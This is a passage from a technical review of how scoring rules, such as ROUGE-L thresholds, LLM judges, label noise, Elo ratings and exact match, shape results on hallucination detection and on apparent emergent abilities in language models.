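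The text of the first version of *The Illusion of Progress* contradicts this table. It says ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, while the abstract says it has high recall and very low precision. ROUGE-L has high precision if correct answers are the positive class, since people judged 30 of the 33 answers it accepted to be correct. But it missed only three hallucinations, whichever class is positive. The revised version corrects one of these passages, but another still praises ROUGE's "high precision".

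The sample isn't representative, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, to study ROUGE's failures. Given the counts above, the two graders must have disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. This selection makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample. ROUGE-L's average precision against the judge's labels on all of Mistral's answers was 0.629 without examples and 0.738 with them. These figures are based on treating the judge as correct, so they can't replace a random sample graded by people.

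The judge also has weaknesses. In 24 of its 27 errors in the sample, it rejected a good answer. Its prompt, as printed, opens with an instruction to answer the question briefly, apparently left over from the prompt for the tested models. The only explanation of the marking task is four examples. Janiak and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of the larger GPT-4.1 and found kappas between 0.854 and 0.939 on the three question sets. This shows that the labels are fairly stable, but two models from the same company may share errors.

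### How much of the change is due to 0.3

Replacing ROUGE-L at 0.3 with a judge changes both the grader and how strict the grading is. With no examples in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers passed under ROUGE-L and 39.0% passed under the judge. Separating the two effects would also require ROUGE-L results at a lower threshold, ideally one that 39% of the answers reach. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes any other threshold. Janiak and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues for 0.3, but it was Kuhn and colleagues who used it with ROUGE-L.

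Three of the paper's own examples show which errors a lower threshold could fix:

| Answer | Reference | ROUGE-L (F1) | Should pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 1813 | 0.15 | yes |
| Elevation | Relief | 0 | yes |
| 23 episodes. | 24 episodes. | 0.50 | no |

A threshold of 0.1 would accept the first answer, which is correct but has extra words. The paper describes this kind of error as the most frequent. The other two errors come from comparing words instead of meanings. No threshold above 0 accepts "Elevation", and any threshold that accepts the sentence about Jane Austen also accepts the wrong number of episodes.

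ROUGE-L scores agree with the judge better before they are converted to labels with a threshold. The raw scores predict the judge's labels with an AUROC of about 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. Without example prompts, no other metric in the study, including BERTScore, did better. Santilli and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 matched human markers better than 0.3 on full-sentence answers to NQ-Open and TriviaQA. A lower threshold would therefore probably have brought the ROUGE-L labels closer to the judge's, but how the detectors would then have ranked is unknown.

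The original EigenScore paper varied only the correctness threshold. Chen and colleagues used an older model, LLaMA-7B, on CoQA, and their detectors included lexical similarity, which measures word overlap among the sampled answers.

| Detector | AUROC, τ = 0.3 | AUROC, τ = 0.5 | AUROC, τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.835 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.793 |
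| Length-normalised entropy | 0.674 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| Perplexity | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.681 |

The detectors' ranking stays the same, but EigenScore's lead grows from 0.006 to 0.042 as the correctness threshold rises. If the trend continued below 0.3, EigenScore would lose first place. Chen and colleagues didn't test that range, where many full-sentence answers to short factual questions score.

### Refusals counted as hallucinations

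Janiak and colleagues use a judge that grades answers "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", but AUROC needs two categories, so they count refusals as hallucinations. This is a choice of threshold. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0.5 and an incorrect answer 0, then τ = 0.75 groups refusals with the errors and τ = 0.25 groups them with the acceptable answers. The higher threshold suits someone who needs an answer to every question, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would use the lower one, because a refusal contains no false statement.

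The choice affects which model seems to hallucinate less. The table shows the share of all questions whose answers count as hallucinations with few-shot prompts, calculated from the judge's accuracy figures and the number of refusals.

| Question set | Llama, refusals included | Mistral, refusals included | Llama, refusals excluded | Mistral, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 70.8% | 64.2% | 51.6% | 61.0% |
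| SQuAD | 81.7% | 77.4% | 59.4% | 71.9% |
| TriviaQA | 30.6% | 30.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Mistral has the lower hallucination rate on all three sets when refusals are included, though TriviaQA is almost a tie, but Llama has the lower rate on all three when they are excluded, because it refused more often. On SQuAD, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 questions. The printed prompts contain no passages, so the models apparently had to answer questions about texts they weren't given. Saying there isn't enough information is a reasonable response to many such questions, yet it counts as a hallucination.

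Refusals can also change the ranking of detectors. If a model refuses a question in all ten sampled answers, the answers mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is close to 0, which indicates high confidence. This lowers semantic entropy's score as a detector if refusals count as hallucinations and raises it if they count as acceptable. Janiak and colleagues report AUROCs only with refusals counted as hallucinations. The effect should be negligible for Mistral on TriviaQA, where it refused two questions without examples in the prompt and eleven with them. It could be large for Llama with few-shot prompts, where refusals make up 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations on both NQ-Open and SQuAD.

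## Picking the correctness rule that favours a method

When Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a judge, the top-ranked hallucination detector changed for both models they tested. A researcher can therefore improve a method's apparent rank just by choosing a different correctness rule. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) measured how much methods could gain this way and proposed several remedies.

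### A search for flattering rules

The study compared 14 uncertainty scores on models' answers to questions from CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The candidate correctness rules included LLM judges and two families of word-overlap scores, ROUGE and BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of up to four words. For the word-overlap scores, the search could also vary the threshold and the length of the runs.

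Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first using a reference result averaged over many LLM judges, and then using whichever correctness rule most improved that method's rank. The table shows nine of the 14 methods.

| Method | Based on | Top-three rate, judge average | Top-three rate, most flattering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | the answer's least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
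| Perplexity | average probability per token | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | probability of the whole answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | variation in meaning | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| EigenScore | spread of hidden states | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| P(True) | the model's verdict on its own answer | 0.250 | 0.375 |
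| TokenSAR | token probabilities weighted by importance | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Most of these rates are multiples of 1/16, so they probably come from 16 combinations of model and question set. If so, minimum token log-probability went from two top-three places to eight. Perplexity's rate of 0.444 is 4/9, which suggests that its two rates don't cover exactly the same comparisons.

Only three methods can be in the top three at once, so under a single rule the methods' top-three rates should add up to about 3. When each method gets the rule that favours it most, the 14 rates add up to 5.25. On average, about five methods per combination could then claim a top-three place, and one of them would often be answer length, which is only a token count.

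The search measures how much a method could gain from selective reporting, but doesn't show that anyone has reported selectively. Part of each gain is luck, as with the search for an optimal cutpoint. The table also doesn't separate the effects of changing the threshold and changing the correctness function.

However, few of these choices would look unusual in a published paper. Among the 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 26 used an LLM judge, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 11 used semantic similarity. The rule couldn't be identified in seven papers. Researchers could also end up with a favourable rule without searching for one, by copying it from an earlier paper on a similar method.

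Some of the available rules are faulty. Widely used code for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, returns 0 if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words. The code for BLEU returns 0 if either has fewer than four. Most references in these question sets have only one or two words, so even an exact match can score 0, as the answer "Canberra" does against the reference "Canberra".

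On CoQA and SQuAD, the judges' rankings of methods agreed more with those from BLEU and ROUGE-2 than with other versions of ROUGE. Ielanskyi and colleagues take this as a sign that judges may be more reliable, but the evidence is weak because BLEU and ROUGE-2 fail on one-word answers.

### How random labelling errors affect AUROC

The paper also derives a general formula for the effect of random labelling errors, which pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. If each label is wrong with probability p, whatever the answer, a true AUROC of A becomes

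$$A_{\text{noisy}} = A(1-p)^2 + (1-A)p^2 + p(1-p) = A(1-2p) + p$$

The three terms in the middle come from pairs with two right labels, two wrong labels and one of each. With p = 0.1, the formula gives the same drops as the earlier example, from 0.80 to 0.74 and from 0.70 to 0.66, so the better method's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

The formula holds only if half the answers are correct, an assumption that Ielanskyi and colleagues state in their appendix. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the rule still mislabels 10% of each class. It rejects 90 correct answers and accepts 10 incorrect ones. Half of the 180 answers labelled incorrect are then actually correct, while only 10 of the 820 labelled correct are actually incorrect.

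Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula that works for any class balance:

$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)A + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Here α is the share of answers labelled correct that are really incorrect, and β is the share of answers labelled incorrect that are really correct. In the example, α is 10/820 = 0.012 and β is 90/180 = 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65. The table shows how the same 10% error rate affects two methods as the class balance changes.

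| Correct answers | True AUROC 0.80 becomes | True AUROC 0.70 becomes | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.080 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.067 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.032 |

Swapping correct and incorrect answers doesn't change the results, so having 10% of answers correct is as harmful as having 90% correct. Random errors still don't reverse the expected order, but chance can more easily reverse a smaller lead.

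The study's own data are often far from balanced. On SQuAD, four of the five models it lists had accuracies between 0.92 and 0.96. At 0.96, a 10% error rate would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.58. (Judges may make fewer errors on questions this easy.)

The correctness threshold τ also affects this, because it sets the class balance. If nearly every answer passes, or nearly every answer fails, one class is small, and a few mislabelled answers from the large class can make up much of it. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers counted as correct at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, so even a low rate of wrong acceptances would have filled much of that group with incorrect answers.

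### Errors that depend on the answer

Unbalanced classes can also make errors that follow a pattern, such as the mutual bias from answer length, more harmful.

Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that a rule wrongly rejects the 90 longest correct answers but makes no other mistakes. It labels 810 answers correct and 190 incorrect. In 47% of the pairs that AUROC compares, both answers are actually correct. Method L treats long answers as uncertain, so it matches the labels in all of these pairs. Method N ignores length and matches them in half. In the other pairs, L is right 70% of the time and N 80%.

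| Method | AUROC, 900 of 1,000 correct | AUROC, 500 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| L, follows length | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| N, ignores length | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The last column repeats the calculation with balanced classes, where the rule rejects the 50 longest of 500 correct answers. The rule makes the same kind of mistake at the same rate in both cases, but it ranks the worse method higher only when the classes are unbalanced.

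Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive a formula for errors that depend on the answer, but it assumes that every method gets half of these mixed pairs right. That assumption holds for random errors, but in the example the formula would give method L an AUROC of 0.61 and would not show the reversal. Their numerical check used randomly generated data, where this problem may not appear.

Labelling errors that depend on the answer aren't always harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of such errors and with enough data, a learning algorithm that approaches the best possible ranking on the faulty labels also approaches it on the true ones. The result concerns the best possible ranking, so it doesn't guarantee that two imperfect methods will come in the same order on both sets of labels.

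### Averaging over judges

The paper's main remedy for question answering is to use many judges. Each judge labels all the answers, the evaluator computes an AUROC from each judge's labels, and the final score is the mean of these AUROCs. The paper lists 16 combinations of judge model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the judge's output is). Eleven use a Llama 3 model, four use a Qwen model and one uses DeepSeek-V3. All the judging cost about $40.

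With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges cut it by about half, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

The halving follows from how it was calculated. The calculation repeatedly drew n AUROCs at random, with replacement, from those of 14 judge calls and measured how much their mean varied. For any list of numbers, the standard deviation of such a mean is the list's standard deviation divided by √n, so using four draws instead of one always halves it. The result would be the same if all 14 judges shared a bias that raised perplexity's AUROC by 0.10.

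Averaging AUROCs also doesn't undo the effect of random errors. If every judge mislabels 10% of the answers in balanced classes, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores about 0.74 with each judge's labels, and the average is also 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing the AUROC would work better. With five judges whose errors are independent, the vote would leave under 1% of the labels wrong and give an AUROC of 0.79.

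Disagreement between judges also helps to find faulty questions. Most of the 15 TriviaQA questions with the greatest disagreement had obvious labelling problems. One asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "Wild Cat". This check can't find mistakes that all the judges make, because they agree on those.

### Errors that judges share

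Neither averaging AUROCs nor voting removes an error that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common such errors are among nine judge models from seven families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

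The study converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

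Varying the prompt or the temperature, as Ielanskyi and colleagues do, hardly changed the number of effective votes. Using different model families didn't help much either, and in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. People disagreed to a medium or high degree on two-thirds of Kohli's items, so judges may share fewer errors when they compare a short answer with a reference. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

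Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 among votes from juries of a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes provide as much information as 1.05 independent votes. The paper also found that stronger judges had a weaker bias towards padded answers, but none of the reported biases disappeared. Averaging the votes will not remove the bias towards padding if every judge shares it.

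Averaging over automated judges can still leave error when compared with human labels. For 12 combinations of model and question set, Ilia and Aziz averaged the best method's AUROC over the automated judges that agreed well with people. This average was lower than the AUROC from human labels in eight combinations, by up to 0.11, and higher in three. The best method's average rank was still between 1.0 and 2.3 out of seven, so averaging over good judges would probably have kept it near the top. Each combination has only 100 answers, and the good judges include some word-overlap rules.

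### Tasks that need no judge

Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose BigCodeBench, where models write Python code that must pass unit tests (small automatic checks), and COLLIE, where models write text that meets stated constraints. The labels don't depend on a judge, but BigCodeBench still uses a threshold. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test, so code that fails one test gets the same label as code that doesn't run.

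COLLIE also allows a direct test of the judges, because the correct labels are known. Most judges ranked the uncertainty methods differently from the exact check. Only the largest models, given a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking that correlated with the exact check's. With the usual prompt, a judge decides whether an answer means the same as the reference, but two texts can meet the same constraints and have entirely different meanings. Every judge given that prompt has this problem, so averaging over judges wouldn't solve it.

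Results from code and constrained text may not carry over to factual questions. EigenScore and G-NLL did well on code, for example, but the paper concludes that no method is best for every kind of task.

Two further tests don't need correctness labels. In the first, a good method should be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, such as SQuAD questions that the passage can't answer. The second test shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty rises too.

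Both tests avoid τ by measuring something other than correctness. The first test penalises the uncertainty method when a model is rightly confident that a passage doesn't contain the answer. In the second, shuffling may leave the needed name or date easy to find, so uncertainty need not rise. The shuffling test also favours different methods. Adjusting for answer length helped there but hurt in practically every other setting, and answer length itself was a very strong predictor.

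### Elo ratings

The last proposal is to combine all the experiments into one Elo rating per method, a system designed for ranking chess players. Each game takes one combination of model and dataset and two uncertainty methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. All methods start at 1,000 points. After each game, method A's rating changes by

$$\Delta R_A = 2\left(S - \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}\right)$$

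where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the fraction is A's expected chance of winning. If the two ratings are equal, the winner gains one point and the loser drops one. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one.

Each rating comes from 100,000 games, enough for the ratings to settle. But the games reuse the same results, from 26 model-dataset combinations plus the tests on unfamiliar and shuffled inputs, so stable ratings don't show that new datasets would give the same order.

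Elo also ignores the size of each win. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.01 AUROC in nine experiments and loses by 0.20 in the tenth. Elo would put A about 380 points ahead, even though B has the higher average. If a biased correctness rule determines the wins, the ratings have the same bias.

The rating also depends on which other methods take part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-copies of a competitor can distort Elo. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, each in two-thirds of experiments. All three get the same rating. Adding a near-copy of B gives A another opponent it usually beats, and A moves into first place. Several of the 14 methods are closely related in this way, including three versions of SAR and two of semantic entropy.

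*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when methods can beat each other in a circle like this, Elo ratings depend on which methods are paired. Ielanskyi and colleagues limit this problem by drawing pairs at random. The problem could return when comparing methods that different papers tested on only partly overlapping tasks, a use they recommend.

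Elo can still be useful when its assumptions fail. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) rejected Elo's statistical model on all eight real datasets they tested, yet Elo often predicted results better than more complex systems did. It had this advantage mainly when data was sparse, with few games per player. But uncertainty methods can all run on the same experiments, so evaluators can simply publish the full table of head-to-head results.

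Counting wins makes one kind of manipulation harder. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. The median model would need training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores and 22 if it averages win rates. This protection relies on the developer having to improve the model's results one task at a time, but a researcher who picks a flattering correctness rule can change the results of every question-answering experiment at once.

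## Exact match and the sudden appearance of abilities

A scoring rule can also affect how models seem to improve as they get larger. In the early 2020s, researchers found that small language models nearly always failed some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, but that accuracy rose sharply once models were large enough. One explanation is that models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. Another is that they improve steadily, but exact match hides this because it gives no credit for almost correct answers. Those models are several generations old, and current ones do such sums easily, but exact match can still hide steady improvement on other tasks.

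### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It measures size partly in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the version with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing with about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but much better with 70 to 280 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either improvement. Dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

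Wei and colleagues warn that exact match can make steady progress look sudden. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, small models in Google's LaMDA family scored near chance, but their cross-entropy loss (the average of −ln of the probability they gave each token of the right answer) still fell as model size increased. However, the sudden jumps in performance remained when the researchers rescored three text-writing tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics that give partial credit. They concluded that exact match was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps.

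### How exact match delays a smooth rise

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric explains many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each correct with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of an exact match is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.90. Token accuracy increases by about the same amount in both steps, but exact match increases more than twice as much in the second step as in the first.

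To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, as it often does in practice. With positive constants a and c, the formulas for an answer of L tokens are

$$p(N) = e^{-(c/N)^a}, \qquad \text{exact match} = p(N)^L = e^{-L(c/N)^a}$$

They compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the answer into the reference. Its average is roughly L(1 − p), so each wrong token adds the same amount to the distance. The table uses a = 0.5, c = 10 million and ten-token answers.

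| Parameters | Token accuracy | Average edit distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.37 | 6.3 | 0.00005 |
| 100 million | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 100 billion | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Exact match reaches the same values as token accuracy (0.37, 0.73, 0.90), but in models 100 times larger, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a), which is 10² here. On a chart with a logarithmic size axis, the two curves therefore have the same shape, with exact match further to the right. The rise in exact match looks sudden because researchers tested models in a range where token accuracy had nearly finished rising and exact match had barely started.

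Small test sets also make abilities seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it will probably seem to lack the ability.

### When errors cluster

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits of the same sum wrong. If token accuracy is 0.90, exact match on ten-token answers can range from 0, if every answer contains exactly one mistake, to 0.90, if a tenth of the answers are wrong throughout and the rest are perfect. If errors were independent, it would be 0.35.

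Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If p is 1.0 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, average token accuracy is again 0.90, but exact match is 0.55.

If errors are independent and all answers have the same length L, a model with token accuracy p has an expected exact-match score of p^L. This score rises with p, so the two metrics rank models in the same order. Clustered errors can reverse that order. Suppose two models each give ten-token answers. Model A gets 90% of its answers perfect and every token of the rest wrong, while model B gets half perfect and makes one mistake in each of the others. B leads on token accuracy by 0.95 to 0.90, but A leads on exact match by 0.90 to 0.50.

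### Arithmetic rescored by edit distance

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact match rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model got exact matches at a rate above chance. Exact match fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

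It is hard to judge how smooth a curve is from four models, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Edit distance is also a crude measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 4,371 + 2,856 = 7,227, the answers 7,237 and 1,227 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 10 and the second by 6,000. A model can also lower its edit distance without learning to add, by learning how long the answer should be or by guessing the first digit. The gradual curve shows that the answers got closer to the reference, but not necessarily that the models got gradually better at addition.

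### The survey of BIG-Bench metrics

If the jumps come from scoring, they should occur mainly under certain metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for them in published BIG-Bench results using an existing "emergence score":

$$E = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the results of successively larger models, and the sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst does. Results of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a score of 4. Results of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60 give 58, because the typical change between successive models is very small compared with the full range.

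At most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence by this score. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since the most common metrics would account for many of the abilities anyway.

The paper also offers an explanation for the jumps that Wei and colleagues found under BLEU and ROUGE. In simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE-L fell sharply when the token error rate rose only slightly. A metric can therefore make steady progress look abrupt even if it gives partial credit.

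### Abrupt curves in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained autoencoders of different sizes, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only images with an error below a cut-off such as 0.003, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly when each character was scored separately, but abruptly when they had to get three in a row right.

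These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring caused the jumps in language models. A threshold also doesn't always create a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures a yes-or-no ability by its pass rate at a threshold τ. This rate changes more abruptly when the scores vary less. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the average score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 as models grow. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the pass rate goes from 2% to 50% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it goes from 37% to 50% to 63%.

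The 2023 paper limits its conclusion to some previously claimed abilities and allows that models may have others that are truly emergent. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained over 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared their performance on 12 benchmarks with their pre-training loss, the cross-entropy loss on the text used for training. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English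 and Chinese.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The turning point remained, but performance rose gradually after it instead of jumping suddenly. They didn't rescore the mathematics problems, where exact match on the final answer could still account for the late start.

Du and colleagues also challenge evidence from the 2023 paper, in which jumps on four LaMDA tasks disappeared under the Brier score. For one question, this score is

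$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (y_j - p_j)^2$$

where p_j is the probability the model gives option j, and y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score has halved, although neither model knows anything about the questions. Du and colleagues think the LaMDA scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat uniform guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller ones may only reflect less overconfidence.

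Another reply comes from training the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size. A chart with one model per size can therefore jump just because one model falls in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one.

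Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its highest-loss token to check whether exact match had created the clusters. This is a continuous counterpart to exact match, since a single bad token spoils the score. The two clusters remained, so individual models in this experiment do differ sharply, even though the average over many models changes smoothly.

They found similar clusters of MMLU scores after retraining a small Qwen2.5 model 80 times, each time with its last layers randomly reset. One cluster scored near 0% because its models couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The clusters differed mostly in whether their models could give a valid answer, so an abrupt rise on a multiple-choice exam doesn't necessarily mean that a model has suddenly learned the subject.

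*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp, random gains within single training runs, in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The gains came when a model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. All of this evidence comes from small or partly reset models, because training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost too much.

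### Do continuous scores make abilities predictable?

Later work by Schaeffer suggests that replacing accuracy with a continuous score is not enough to forecast abilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

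On one science benchmark, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1 reduced that share to about 40%. The share was no higher for the Brier score, and it was lower still for accuracy.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the others get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.5, it answers incorrectly. A forecast of accuracy must therefore also predict how probability moves among the wrong options. The log-probability of the right answer avoids this difficulty, but it can improve while the wrong options gain just as much probability.

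Forecasts based on pre-training loss are often unreliable too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or improved abruptly. Scores on a commonsense quiz improved smoothly in one research group's tests but rose and fell in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

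A continuous score designed for the task can predict accuracy much better than loss on general web text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's written solution and record measures such as how often the model's top guess matches the expert's next token. They used a weighted combination of 80 such measures to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual accuracy, compared with 0.36 for web-text loss. In a separate test, the method forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

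The ranking result still depends on accuracy scores, because Patel and colleagues chose the weights using accuracy on four benchmarks before testing them on two others. They used 60% of the models to choose the weights but tested on all 18, so the correlation may be lower for a set of entirely new models. The best single measure chosen this way reached a correlation of only 0.54. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also conclude from earlier research that a good choice of metric helps but doesn't make abilities reliably predictable.

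### When only a perfect answer is useful

Partial credit can measure a model's progress better than exact match does, but it can be a worse measure of how useful the model is. Someone who needs a ten-digit total gains little from a model that gets nine digits right. Wei and colleagues left two tasks out of their partial-credit test, including one on unscrambling words, because only exact match made sense for them. On such tasks, a model can become useful abruptly even if it improves steadily. The same is true of jobs with many steps where one failed step ruins the result.

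A forecaster can still predict a smooth score and then work out when it will cross the required threshold. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose the loss on a task falls with size x as L∞ + Cx^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that it never goes below. The loss reaches a threshold ε at

$$x = \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The order in which two abilities appear can depend on the threshold. Suppose a model with x billion parameters has a loss of x^(−0.5) on task A and 3/x on task B, and it counts as having an ability once its loss falls to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, ability A appears at 4 billion parameters and B at 6 billion. With a threshold of 0.1, B appears first, at 30 billion, and A appears at 100 billion.

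Forecasts also become less reliable when the threshold is close to the floor. With C = 1, α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, raising the floor from 0.40 to 0.45 moves the predicted crossing from 100 billion to 400 billion parameters.

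## Agents scored against a human or expert reference

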